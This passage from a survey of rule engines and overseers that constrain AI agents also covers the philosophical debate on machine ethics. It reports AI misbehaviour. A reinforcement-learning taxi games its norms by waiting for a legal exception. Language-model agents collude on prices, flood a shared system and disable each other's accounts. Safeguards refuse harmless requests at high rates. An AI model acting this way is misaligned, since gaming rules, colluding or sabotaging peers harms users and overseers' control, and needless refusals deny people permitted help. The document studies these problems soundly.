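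Alcaraz tested the design on a ten-by-ten grid, with two stakeholders and rules against speeding, stopping on the road and driving on the pavement. Training took two million steps, or about ten minutes on a laptop. In the first version of the task, the taxi learned to avoid violations and scored 77 points, two short of the maximum possible without breaking a rule. In another version, a simulated human operator sometimes enforced the speed limit when the taxi would otherwise have been exempt, and the taxi learned to obey. A variant of the agent that tolerated one expected violation took a short cut across the pavement and earned more than the strict agent.

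In a further version, waiting carried no penalty until the taxi had a passenger. The taxi got the highest possible score, 140.5, without a single violation, by exploiting an exception. A taxi with a passenger in the evening counted as late, and a late taxi outside the city could break the speed limit. The taxi therefore waited until evening before it picked anyone up. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to adopting a dog during a COVID-19 lockdown to be allowed outside. Neither a count of violations nor a filter that checks one move at a time can detect it, since every move was lawful. The thesis proposes ways of reducing norm avoidance and tests them on small decision problems.

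The pipeline also includes ARIA, an algorithm that learns the exceptions to a known norm from data and represents them as a graph of arguments. Over six standard datasets, ARIA classified 91.5 per cent of cases correctly on average, compared with 89.5 per cent for a support vector machine, a common statistical classifier. That lead comes entirely from one dataset on heart disease, where the support vector machine scored 57.8 per cent. On the other five, ARIA was about two points behind. None of the six datasets concerns norms; their subjects include flowers, wines and votes in Congress. On a seventh, which records people's choices about whom a self-driving car should save, ARIA's graph matched 98.4 per cent of the test cases. Exceptions learned from such data reflect what people chose, even if they chose badly.

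### Filtering compared with shaping rewards

A filter gives the firmer guarantee for a single step. Neufeld and colleagues sketch a proof that the moves their supervisor approves never violate a norm, given its facts and rules, though it may find no move to approve. But a permitted move can lead to a position where every move is forbidden. Alcaraz raises this objection, and the verified rescue robot failed similarly when it moved to a corner from which it could not reach the second human. An agent that learns from rewards can plan ahead, as when an agent in Chaput and colleagues' grid learns to store energy before a shortage, even though the judges rate only the current step.

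Chaput and colleagues acknowledge that shaped rewards do not guarantee that the agent will obey. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) presents penalties that can represent exceptions, deadlines and duties that follow a breach. According to an article on AIhub, however, designers had to tune these penalties by trial and error, and the agent's best policy was not guaranteed to minimise violations. A newer version treats each norm as a separate objective. Separate estimates, as in π-NoCCHIO, avoid the need to choose a penalty, but they are reliable only if the agent has had enough training.

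Filters handle rule changes better. The "danger" rule took effect in Pac-Man as soon as Neufeld and colleagues added it. Chaput and colleagues' agents adapted because they never stopped learning, but such an agent may break a new rule many times before it learns to follow it. In π-NoCCHIO, an operator can switch a familiar norm on or off after training, but a new norm requires more training.

Filtering requires the agent to run a theorem prover at every step and forgo any reward the forbidden actions would have brought. Shaping moves the work into training, so a trained π-NoCCHIO agent no longer needs the avatars, which also keeps the stakeholders' arguments private. Chaput and colleagues' experiments cannot show how much their judges reduced performance, because the judges' ratings were the only reward the agents received.

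Another option is to check a trained agent's policy against obligations written in logic and then modify the policy until it meets them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas proposed this in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) and demonstrated it on small grid worlds and on simplified models of neural networks' policies.

Designers can also combine filtering and shaping. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses the Pac-Man supervisor to punish violations during training, and the supervisor can keep running as a filter afterwards. This seems the best arrangement for an agent whose rules may change. Training would teach the agent to avoid positions where every available action breaks a rule, and the filter could enforce a new rule at once, before the agent had learned to plan for it.

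## Rule engines for language-model agents, 2023 to 2026

Pac-Man has at most five moves, so a supervisor can check each one. An agent built on a large language model can write any message and use any tool its owner connects it to, such as a payment system or a customer database. Such agents appeared after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and by 2026 companies were using them for customer support, software development and payments. These agents also interact with one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses three incidents involving groups of agents and warns that the safety properties of single agents often do not carry over to groups.

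Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments with groups of its Claude models. In one run, agents sent 2.4 million job requests to a limited computer system they shared, which accepted 117. In a pricing game, three to eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. They had agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and they still matched each other's prices to the penny when they could only read the public listings.

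A third experiment resembles the dispute between Anna's and Ben's assistants, except that there was no calendar program to settle it. Three agents were each told to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that kept shutting down each other's programs. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce. With two older models, most runs ended by force or without a settlement. A simple rule could have stopped the agents from disabling accounts, but someone would still have had to decide whose orders took priority.

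Developers often write such rules into the agent's instructions, or ask a second language model to judge what the agent does. Both methods reduce violations but do not rule them out. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, found that ordinary program code could enforce 74 per cent of the stated safety and security requirements in three sets of test tasks for agents, nearly always with a simple check. One such check blocks the cancellation of a flight that the passenger has already taken. When the rules were only in the instructions, agents broke enforceable ones in 20 to 78 per cent of tasks. The checks removed a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before.

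### One action through AgenticRei

Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, describe a governor called AgenticRei. It uses a version of Rei, the policy language mentioned earlier, and runs entirely outside the language model. Suppose a company's agent tries to export a dataset of customer records:

1. **Extraction.** The software that runs the agent checks that the call has the right form. AgenticRei then intercepts the call and reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource: (this agent, export, customer records). It discards any credential from an issuer that the policy does not trust.
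2. **Evaluation.** A logic engine looks for rules that match and returns one of three verdicts: permit, prohibit or deny by default. It denies by default when no rule applies, and also when something goes wrong, such as a timeout.
3. **Application.** If the verdict is "permit", the export goes ahead and the agent receives a note of any duties that come with it. Otherwise the export does not happen, and the agent receives a message about the violation.

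AgenticRei treats messages between agents in the same way. This resembles the electronic institutions of the 2000s, whose governors forwarded only valid bids. AgenticRei also records which rule matched and which version of the policy was in force, so an auditor can later find out why an export went ahead.

### A ban with an exception

Besides permissions and prohibitions, Rei has obligations, dispensations and meta-policies. AgenticRei can attach an obligation to a permission. For example, an agent may install software on a company computer, but must then notify the head of information security. A dispensation releases an agent from an obligation. Rei's meta-policies rank conflicting rules and determine what happens when no rule applies.

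The policy for exporting data consists of four rules:

1. No agent may export a regulated dataset.
2. An agent may export a regulated dataset if it has a credential from the company's compliance authority.
3. Rule 2 takes priority over rule 1.
4. Anything without an explicit permission is forbidden.

| Request | Matching rules | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated dataset, credential from the compliance authority | 1 and 2 | Permit |
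| Regulated dataset, credential from another issuer | 1 | Prohibit |
| Regulated dataset, no credential | 1 | Prohibit |
| Unregulated dataset | Neither 1 nor 2 | Deny by default |

The last row shows that the company would need another permission for ordinary datasets. Rules 1 and 3 are redundant here, because rule 4 alone would block every request that rule 1 blocks. They matter when another policy grants a wider permission, such as letting the members of a project export its data. Someone must then rank that permission against the ban too.

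Joshi and colleagues argue that the policy engines now common in industry cannot express this example, because they settle conflicts by a fixed default or by the order of the rules. In any engine that allows conditions, a programmer could get the same verdicts by writing the exception into the ban. The advantage of a separate priority rule is that an auditor can find it and a higher authority can control who changes it.

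### Payments, duties and delays

A second example adds an obligation and a dispensation. A payments agent may not make a high-value payment on its own. It may make one with a credential from the treasury, but it must then file a report with the US financial crimes authority within 15 days. If the other party is on a legal list of exempt persons, a dispensation removes the duty to report. Any action without a permission is again forbidden.

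| Payment | Apparent intention | Result of the published rules |
|---|---|---|
| High-value, no approval | Blocked | Blocked |
| High-value, approved | Allowed, report due | Allowed, report due |
| High-value, approved, exempt party | Allowed, no report | Allowed, no report |
| Small, no approval | Allowed | Blocked by default |
| Small, approved | Allowed, no report | Allowed, report due |

The last two rows are wrong because the policy's only permission requires treasury approval regardless of the payment's size. The mistake is easy to correct, but a rule engine would enforce it until somebody noticed.

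As in AMELI, duties depend on enforcement. AgenticRei registers the duty to report along with a deadline, and raises an alarm if the deadline is missed.

In preliminary measurements on one machine, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds. The query to the logic engine took less than 1 millisecond, and communication between programs took the rest. The prototype simulates credential checks by comparing the issuer's name with the policy, but does not verify a cryptographic signature. Joshi and colleagues were still working on connecting it to the systems on which companies run their agents. They support the design with worked policies and these timings, but do not report how often it would rightly or wrongly stop a real agent.

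### From security rules to ethical ones

All these examples concern security, privacy and legal compliance, where the relevant facts are usually on record. A database can show that a dataset is regulated, and a credential can show that the treasury approved a payment. But whether Ben's assistant breaks a rule against deceiving colleagues depends on what it believes and what its message would lead Anna to believe, and neither appears in a record of who messaged whom.

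Authority is also clearer inside a company. Its compliance office may rank an exception above a ban because the company controls both the agent and the data, whereas Anna's and Ben's assistants have no common owner.

Denying actions by default, like holding fire in Arkin's design, works only where doing nothing is acceptable. An ethical rule engine would need duties to act, and its default would need to depend on the harm of doing nothing.

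Some wrongs also don't consist of any single forbidden act. Each price in Anthropic's pricing game was one that a shop might lawfully charge. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, make this point about groups of agents in general, and propose a supervisor that keeps a running total of deviations from the norms. At each step it adds:

Σ αᵢ × max(0, −φᵢ)

Here φᵢ measures how well the agents satisfy norm i and is negative if they violate it, and αᵢ is the weight of that norm. The total shows the combined effect of many small violations that would each seem tolerable. But it stays at zero if no step violates any norm, so designers would also need a norm about the group, such as that prices should not stay far above costs. Batzorig and colleagues allow for such terms but give only illustrative results.

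### Springdrift's ranked norms

Seamus Brady's Springdrift, a system for running one language-model agent continuously for weeks, has a rule engine with explicitly ethical categories. Brady (2026), in *Springdrift*, calls it a normative calculus and bases it on the Stoic ethics of the philosopher Lawrence Becker. It compares propositions about what the user wants with propositions about the agent's character, which the operator writes in advance. Each proposition has three parts:

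- An operator: Required, Ought or Indifferent.
- A level. From highest to lowest, the main ones are ethics, law, prudence, social and political matters, physical safety, environment, community, professional ethics, economics, etiquette and day-to-day operations.
- A mark showing whether anyone could possibly fulfil it.

The calculus compares each user proposition with each character proposition by going through these rules in order:

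1. Ignore a proposition that is impossible to fulfil.
2. Ignore a proposition marked Indifferent.
3. If the character proposition is Required at the level of ethics, it wins absolutely.
4. If the levels differ, the higher level wins.
5. If the levels are the same, the stronger operator wins.
6. If no rule has produced a winner, both propositions stand.

Because rule 4 comes before rule 5, a mild ethical recommendation defeats a strict legal requirement. Prudence also outranks physical safety, an order that many operators would want to change.

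In Brady's main example, a user tells the agent to send a client a report that the operator has not reviewed. The user's side has two propositions and the agent's character has three:

| User's proposition | Character: professional, Required | Character: legal, Required | Character: ethical, Ought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, Required | Compatible | Character wins | Character wins |
| Operational, Ought | Character wins | Character wins | Character wins |

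Eight more rules turn these results into a verdict. One prohibits the action if a proposition at the legal level or above has won by rank, so the agent refuses. It can explain that the operator's authority over such reports outranks the request, and list the rules that led to the refusal.

A second example undermines the first by interpreting the same rule in the opposite way. The user asks for research on European AI law, an operational request that loses to the same three character propositions. Yet the verdict is "flourishing", which means the agent may proceed. Brady explains that the prohibition applies only when a user's proposition *overrides* a legal one. On that reading, the prohibition would not have stopped the report either, since the user's side won none of the comparisons.

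The published sequence of checks has another problem. A language model first scores how far an action departs from what the operator wants. By default, an action that scores below 0.35 goes ahead without reaching the calculus. But one of the eight rules orders a revision whenever the score is 0.35 or more, so no action that reaches the calculus can receive the verdict "flourishing".

### What the exhaustive test covered

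Fourteen levels, three operators and two possibility marks give 84 kinds of proposition and 84 × 84 = 7,056 pairs. Brady ran the calculus on every pair. Each pair had an outcome, repeated runs gave the same results, and making a proposition stronger never weakened its position.

The program passed a test of consistency, but the published counts do not match the published rules. At least one proposition is impossible in 5,292 of the pairs, but the rule about impossible propositions accounts for only 3,528, the number of pairs in which the *user's* proposition is impossible. The other counts follow the same pattern, so the program apparently applies the first two rules only to the user's side. A norm in the agent's character that nobody could obey would therefore still defeat a request.

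Brady also ran Springdrift for 23 days with one operator. The scoring system made 4,835 evaluations, and about 37 per cent led to a revision or a refusal. Brady attributes this high rate largely to ongoing development and does not report how many of the decisions were correct. He describes the calculus as experimental and says that the exhaustive test does not show that it makes an agent safe.

### A language model as adjudicator

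An adjudicator can also be a language model. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, describe CHAL, in which several language-model agents challenge each other's beliefs and another model judges each exchange. The adjudicator scores the challenger and the defender from 0 to 1 on logic and on ethics, and combines the scores:

score = logic weight × logic score + ethics weight × ethics score

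If one side leads by at least a set margin, it wins. Otherwise, the exchange is unresolved. Suppose the challenger gets 0.8 for logic and 0.4 for ethics, the defender gets 0.5 and 0.8, and the margin is 0.1. These figures are invented, but they show how much the weights matter:

| Weights | Challenger | Defender | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic only | 0.8 | 0.5 | Challenger wins |
| Equal | 0.6 | 0.65 | Unresolved |
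| Ethics only | 0.4 | 0.8 | Defender wins |

Giovannelli and Kent observed such a reversal when they set up debates about free will between an "Empiricist" and a "Supernaturalist", with ten debates for each of three adjudicators. The Empiricist did better when the adjudicator used logic alone or gave weight to both logic and duty-based ethics. The Supernaturalist did better, with similar arguments, when the adjudicator used only duty-based ethics. The choice of ethical system influenced the answer to a question about what exists, which is a good reason to keep disputes of fact separate from disputes of value.

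| | Springdrift's calculus | CHAL's adjudicator |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same propositions always give the same verdict | The same exchange may get different scores in another run |
| Explanation | A list of the rules applied | Reasoning in ordinary language |
| Breadth | Only matters already expressed as ranked propositions | Any argument that someone can put into words |

CHAL's explanations are easier to read, but nothing guarantees that the stated reasons produced the scores. Springdrift's list of rules records the calculation exactly but does not show why the user's request counted as professional rather than legal. The difference in repeatability is also smaller than it appears in the table. A language model's scores determine which propositions enter Springdrift's calculus, so two runs on the same email could start with different propositions and reach different verdicts.

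### Translating rules into logic

A tool call is almost a logical formula already, because it names an action and its object in a fixed format, but free text has to be translated into one. If Ben's assistant writes that Ben "has to look after himself on Thursday", a person or program has to judge whether this reveals a medical reason. Many rules are equally vague. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 tests of agents' safety and security and found that 85 per cent stated no verifiable requirement. One required the agent to refuse anything "unsafe" without defining the word.

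Designers can translate the rules themselves in advance, and people can check the result. It is slow work, since an experienced specialist can encode perhaps four or five pages of law a day. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, tested whether language models could do it, using part of an Australian code on telephone customers' complaints. One clause lets a company close a complaint only under certain conditions, such as the customer's consent. Its translation needs both of these rules:

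- complaint(X) ⇒ [O] ¬closeComplaint(X)
- complaint(X), consentConsumer(X) ⇒ [P] closeComplaint(X)

[O] marks an obligation and [P] marks a permission. One translation included the permissions but omitted the first rule. An overseer that allows anything the rules don't forbid would then let the company close any complaint.

The models always correctly identified whether something was obligatory, permitted or forbidden, but made more mistakes with the rules' conditions. In the most precise setup, 80.56 per cent of the generated rules fully matched an expert's rule. The best setups reproduced 69.23 per cent of the expert's rules. Some of the generated rules that did not match were legitimate ones that the expert had left out.

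Experts also disagree with each other. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders independently translated the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act into rules. Only about 3 per cent of their rules had the same meaning, rising to between 26 and 53 per cent after the coders agreed on common terms. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but no model can match every expert when the experts differ.

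*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a way to check a model's translation of a rule into logic without an expert's translation to compare it with. A model turns the rule into a formula, turns the formula back into English, and translates that English into a second formula. A program then tests whether the two formulas are logically equivalent. On two Texas legal codes, rules that failed the test had drifted in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as rules that passed, according to an automatic measure. A rule would still pass if both formulas contained the same misreading.

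*Know Your Limits* (2026) calls translation from text into logic the main bottleneck in legal reasoning systems that combine language models with logic solvers. A model may add an assumption that the text does not contain, and the solver will then draw valid conclusions from that assumption.

### Translating each case into facts

The facts of each case also need translation, and nobody has time to check them all by hand. Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, had a language model extract facts from a question and gave them to an answer set solver, which applied the policy. They compared this with giving a model the whole policy and asking for the answer. Each range below covers four models:

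| Task | Model applies the policy | Solver applies the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 1–38% correct | 61–100% correct |
| Income tax | 0–10% | 31% |
| Basketball transfers | 12–39% | 36–50% |
| Workplace conduct | 95–96% | 93–97% |

The solver helped greatly with baggage fees, where the facts are weights, routes and numbers of bags. All four models scored 31 per cent on income tax despite differing widely in size, which suggests that most of the errors came from the logical version of the tax rules they shared. Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in some of their translations into logic. They used open-weight models, and stronger models might reduce the solver's advantage by applying the policy directly.

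The solver brought no clear benefit in judging workplace conduct. The model already makes the ethical judgement during extraction, when it classifies a remark as meant to cause harm, so little logic is left for the solver to apply.

Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, let the logic work with uncertain judgements instead. A model estimates the probability of statements such as "the request is harmful" and "the response is harmful", and a probabilistic logic program works out which policy rules are probably broken. They tested it on 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones, with another language model assessing the results:

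| Safeguard | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Policy in the instructions | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Language model as judge | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful answers than the judge but also refused 23 more harmless requests. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of error is. PL-Guard took about 30 seconds per request, including the time to write the answer, while AgenticRei checked a typed call in less than a hundredth of a second.

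Better engineering can reduce such errors, but it cannot eliminate them for every policy. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the policy. This result extends to written text the kind of limit that Englert and colleagues found for the railway switch. It does not predict how often a guard will fail in practice, and exact enforcement remains possible for many narrow policies.

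Disagreements between models that read the same text can serve as a warning. In *Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Shan, Zhang and Liu, 2026), three models filled in a form about a software vulnerability. In one case, two entered that attackers had a working method and the third entered "unknown". A majority vote recorded the method as confirmed, so the policy required an immediate repair. Shan and colleagues' alternative records the field as "conflicting", tries every value the field could have, and acts only if they all lead to the same action. Here they led to three different actions, so it took none.

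This avoids a weakness of the 2021 adjudicator, which could act on a count of believers while the facts were still in dispute. Of 36 test cases, 24 called for action and 12 called for waiting. The majority vote wrongly acted in one of the 12 and the cautious rule in none, but the cautious rule acted in only 17 of the 24, compared with 20 for the vote. Neither rule can detect an error that all the models share. In a separate test, a model filled in such forms and recorded the correct value in 83.3 per cent of the fields where the text gave an answer.

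## Should software be given ethical judgement? The dispute since 2006

Every overseer described so far relies on people to supply its norms and rankings, and often its facts. Some philosophers object to giving software ethical judgement even if people supply all of these correctly. They are responding to claims like that of Colin Allen, Wendell Wallach and Iva Smit, who wrote in 2006 that machines would increasingly need "ethical subroutines" as they became more sophisticated and worked in more kinds of environment. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examined this and other reasons for building such machines and found none convincing.

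### Ethics as a set of rules

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, made two arguments against autonomous weapons. The premises of one apply to software of any kind:

1. Software can exercise moral judgement only if people can write moral judgement down as a complete list of principles.
2. People cannot do this.
3. Software therefore cannot exercise moral judgement.

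*Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a blog post about the paper, traces the second premise to philosophers such as John McDowell. He argued in 1979 that mechanically following any moral code, however carefully written, will sometimes lead to a result that seems wrong. Jonathan Dancy holds that moral judgement always responds to the details of the particular case, and that general principles play no part in it.

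Suppose Ben's software assistant has a rule against telling colleagues about his health. Ben faints at work, and a colleague asks the assistant whether Ben has diabetes. The programmer adds an exception for emergencies, and someone then invents an emergency to find out about Ben's illness. Defeasible logic lets the programmer add each exception without rewriting the rule. But someone must first recognise that a new case is an exception, and if McDowell is right, no further rule can cover every such case.

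One reply rejects the first premise. According to the blog post, a machine could infer its own principles from a large set of examples, or engineers could copy the workings of a human brain. Language models have since strengthened this reply, because they can assess arguments that no programmer anticipated. But the reply defends ethical judgement in software generally and gives little support to logic-based overseers, because a designer who relies on learned judgement gives up the readable rules that were the reason for using logic.

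Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, offer a reply that keeps the rules. They derive ethical principles from the requirement that an agent's reasons be consistent. Their target is the work of Susan and Michael Anderson, whose program learned a principle from the verdicts of ethicists. In one of the Andersons' cases, a patient refuses a medicine that would make him slightly more comfortable, and the program has to decide whether to notify a supervisor. It scores both options on three duties:

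| Option | Avoid harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Do not notify | 0 | −1 | 2 |

The ethicists' verdict is not to notify, and the program searches for a principle that fits this verdict and others. Hooker and Kim object that people's moral intuitions change with irrelevant details of the situation. They also object to the scores. If sending an innocent manager to prison would benefit 10,000 shareholders by one point each, the violation of her autonomy would have to score −10,001 to prevent it. With only one shareholder, a much smaller penalty would be enough, even though the wrong done to her is the same.

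Their own method treats an action as having the form C ⇒ A, "if these reasons apply, do this". They apply it to someone who steals a watch from a shop:

1. The thief's reasons are that he would like a new watch and that he can get away with stealing one.
2. If these reasons justify the theft for him, they justify it for everyone to whom they apply.
3. If everyone with these reasons stole watches, shops would lock the watches away.
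4. The thief could then no longer get away with it, so his own reasons would not apply.

In symbols, a plan of agent a is acceptable only if

◇P(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)))

P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ means "agent a can rationally believe that". The agent must be able to rationally believe that the plan would still work if everyone with the same reasons adopted it. The thief cannot rationally believe this, so the theft is wrong, a conclusion that does not rely on any intuition about stealing.

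The result depends on how someone describes the agent's reasons. Hooker and Kim imagine an ambulance driver who uses the siren because he is late for a meeting with his boss. The plan passes under that description because such meetings are rare and the city would tolerate the practice. They answer that the driver's real reason is more general, that it is important to be on time, and that a plan based on this reason fails. They therefore require the most general description that is true to the agent's reasoning. They concede that people still have to find this description and supply the facts, but regard both as factual matters. Finding the description, however, seems to need much of the judgement that McDowell thought no code could replace.

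Their principles can also have surprising results. Hooker and Kim conclude that notifying the supervisor does not violate the patient's autonomy, because it does not interfere with anything he plans to do, and his wish that the supervisor not know is only a preference. By the same reasoning, telling Anna about Ben's hospital appointment would not violate his autonomy unless it disrupted his plans, though it might fail another of their tests. Many people would count this against the principle, but they would be relying on intuition, so the disagreement is partly about whether intuitions are evidence in ethics.

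Software might be worth using even if it has no moral judgement. The blog post imagines a soldier who has sound judgement but is slow and misreads situations, and so attacks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time. It compares this soldier with a weapon that has no moral judgement and attacks the wrong target 5 per cent of the time. Purves and colleagues accept that machines may make fewer mistakes of fact and execution. Their other argument is meant to apply even to a machine whose decisions are as good as a person's.

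### Acting for moral reasons

That argument concerns why an agent acts:

1. Whoever makes a grave decision, such as whether to kill someone in war, should act for the right moral reasons.
2. Acting for moral reasons requires mental states that software does not have.
3. There is therefore a strong objection to letting software make such decisions, however good they are.

Purves and colleagues compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier who follows orders but is not moved by moral reasons. An army may not be able to keep out every such person, but it should not recruit them as a matter of policy. They accept the odd consequence that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians is open to an objection that does not apply to an ordinary landmine, since only the first kind chooses whom to kill. They add that other considerations can outweigh the objection, and sparing civilians would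 be an obvious one. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply to their paper, disputes the argument.

The comparison with a sociopath is weaker for an overseer that only applies rules. People fear sociopaths largely because they may break the rules when it suits them, and a rule engine has no interests. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), eight researchers comment on van Wynsberghe and Robbins's case. Two of them, Susan and Michael Anderson, see an advantage in machines lacking the qualities that make people morally responsible, because they say nobody wants a machine that can choose to act unethically.

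Part of the dispute is about the word "agent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, which describes the debate in early 2026, distinguishes a "thick" notion of moral agency from a "thin" one. A thick moral agent knows about the world and can act in it, act on reasons and feel suffering or joy. A thin agent is anything that does something. Every overseer in the earlier sections is a thin agent, but few researchers would call any of them a thick one. The encyclopedia also cites an argument that language models fall short of moral agency because they do not generate their own norms and their interactions do not shape them.

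Some philosophers hold that anything that behaves like a moral agent is one. *Moral zombies* replies that engineers may never build a program that fully matches a human moral agent's behaviour. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* draws on virtue ethics to argue that virtue depends on the reasons for acting. Even if a machine behaved exactly as a virtuous person would, its behaviour might reveal nothing about those reasons.

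Bringsjord and colleagues agree that software has no emotions or subjective experience, and they accept that this may make their agents "zombies". They reply that logic can represent the structure of both, and that a program can use this structure to make decisions that benefit people. They compare this with physics, where scientists can express the theory of relativity in logic without the feeling Einstein may have had for what simultaneity is.

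Whether structure is enough depends on the task. To advise a squad about an occupied building, the adjudicator has to represent the harm to the people inside, but it does not have to feel anything. An apology is different because its value depends on someone meaning it. If Ben's assistant insults Anna, a program can work out that she is owed an apology and write one, but the message is worth little unless Ben means what it says.

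It is less clear whether structure is enough for noticing what matters. People often realise that a remark has hurt a colleague before they can name a rule it broke, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins cite philosophers who consider emotion a necessary part of moral judgement. A program with a formal theory of hurt feelings can reason about them only once it has the information that someone is hurt. The small logic used for the drones and the radar also had no operator for emotion, so the scenario does not test the reply, which describes what a future adjudicator might represent.

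### Responsibility for mistakes

Suppose that the smart home described earlier calls the police about a teenager whose marijuana turns out to be medical. His parents want to know who is to blame. Robert Sparrow raised this problem for autonomous weapons in 2007, and the same reasoning applies to overseers:

1. People should not hand a grave decision to a system unless someone can fairly answer for its mistakes.
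2. If an autonomous system decides, its designers may not have foreseen the decision, its users did not make it, and the system itself cannot take the blame.
3. People should therefore not hand grave decisions to such a system.

Philosophers call the situation in the second premise a responsibility gap. Such a gap is more likely with agents that learn than with overseers that follow written rules. An investigator could find out from the overseer's record that the house called the police because a certification authority had ranked legality first and the sensor data indicated recreational use. AgenticRei, the governor for language-model agents, keeps a similar record.

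Such a record shows who contributed to the decision, but it does not divide the blame between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people already share responsibility for cars. The manufacturer answers for technical safety, the driver for the driving, the mechanic for maintenance and the authorities for the road. It also mentions the view that nobody may be responsible for some bad outcomes, and that people should concentrate on distributing the risks fairly. On that view, the parents should ask who was exposed to the risk of a false report, who benefited from the system and who decided to install it. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* challenges the more common assumption that robots cannot be responsible in the way people are.

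The answer also depends on whether an overseer recommends or acts:

| What the overseer does | Example | Who can still prevent a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a decision | The adjudicator for the hospital building | The person who receives the recommendation |
| Blocks an action | AgenticRei, when it stops an export of data | Anyone with the authority to override the block |
| Takes an action | The smart home, when it calls the police | Nobody, once it has called |

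Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give Corti as an example of a system that only advises. It monitors emergency calls for breathing and speech patterns that suggest a heart attack and passes the result to the operator, who makes the decision and remains responsible for it. Bringsjord and colleagues likewise designed their adjudicator to give recommendations to people.

A recommendation leaves a person responsible only if that person could realistically have rejected it. Ben Byford, one of the researchers who replied to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, cites a finding that it may be too optimistic to expect the occupants of a self-driving car to stay alert. He adds that decisions about vehicles and share trading often come too fast for people to consider. A commander who receives the adjudicator's verdict may have more time, but may know nothing about the building except what the same drones and radar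 reported. In that case, the adjudicator has in practice made the decision.

Experiments suggest that people blame machines and humans differently. Nallur and colleagues describe studies by Bertram Malle, Matthias Scheutz and others in which either a person or a robot could save four people by an action that would kill one. Participants had similar views on what the person and the robot should do. But they blamed the robot more than the person for doing nothing, and blamed the two about equally for acting. If this is also true of overseers, designs that do nothing by default will attract more blame than a cautious person would.

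These studies did not examine whether people would let a robot make such decisions. Even if most people would, that would not show that doing so is right. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish acceptance from acceptability, and point out that people accept phone software that tracks their location although this tracking may conflict with their values.

### Who may choose the ethics

Even if someone is responsible for an overseer, that person may have had no right to impose its values on others. This objection can be stated as follows:

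1. An overseer that settles ethical conflicts must apply some ethical theory or ranking of values.
2. People disagree about which one is right, and will probably continue to do so.
3. Nobody is entitled to force a disputed ethical view on people who reject it.
4. Nobody is therefore entitled to impose such an overseer on them.

The council in the smart home illustrates the first premise, since its verdict changed with the order of values. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins support the second premise by citing Ryan Tonkens, who considers the whole project pointless because universal agreement on a theory is impossible.

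Designers could try to avoid choosing by asking the public. An online experiment published in 2018 asked millions of people what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. Most wanted it to swerve and kill one person instead of five, but most also thought it should generally spare high-status people over low-status people, and fit people over overweight people. Wright (2018) argues in *Rightful Machines* that such results are largely irrelevant to what the car should do, because preferring something does not give a majority the right to impose it.

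Wright instead proposes that machines enforce duties of justice and leave contested ethics alone. Kant distinguished duties of justice, which he called duties of right, from ethical duties. Duties of right protect each person's freedom as far as it is compatible with everyone else's, so a state may enforce them. Ethical duties also require people to act for the right reasons, which nobody can force another person to do. For example, people have an ethical duty to keep their promises, but a legal duty to keep only those that meet the public criteria for a contract.

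This division has practical advantages for a designer. Duties of right concern outward conduct, so an overseer can check compliance without knowing what an agent intended, which it would need to know under the doctrine of double effect. Legal duties also have to be precise, which makes them easier to translate into logic. And a machine can comply with them without having motives, so its lack of moral reasons no longer matters.

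Not every law is just, so Wright adds a test from Kant. A law is just only if it is possible for everyone to consent to it. A law that reserved power for a hereditary class would fail. The argument has a simple logical form:

1. It must be possible for everyone to consent to public law.
2. This is possible only under certain conditions, which include freedom, equality and the rule of law.
3. Public law must therefore secure those conditions.

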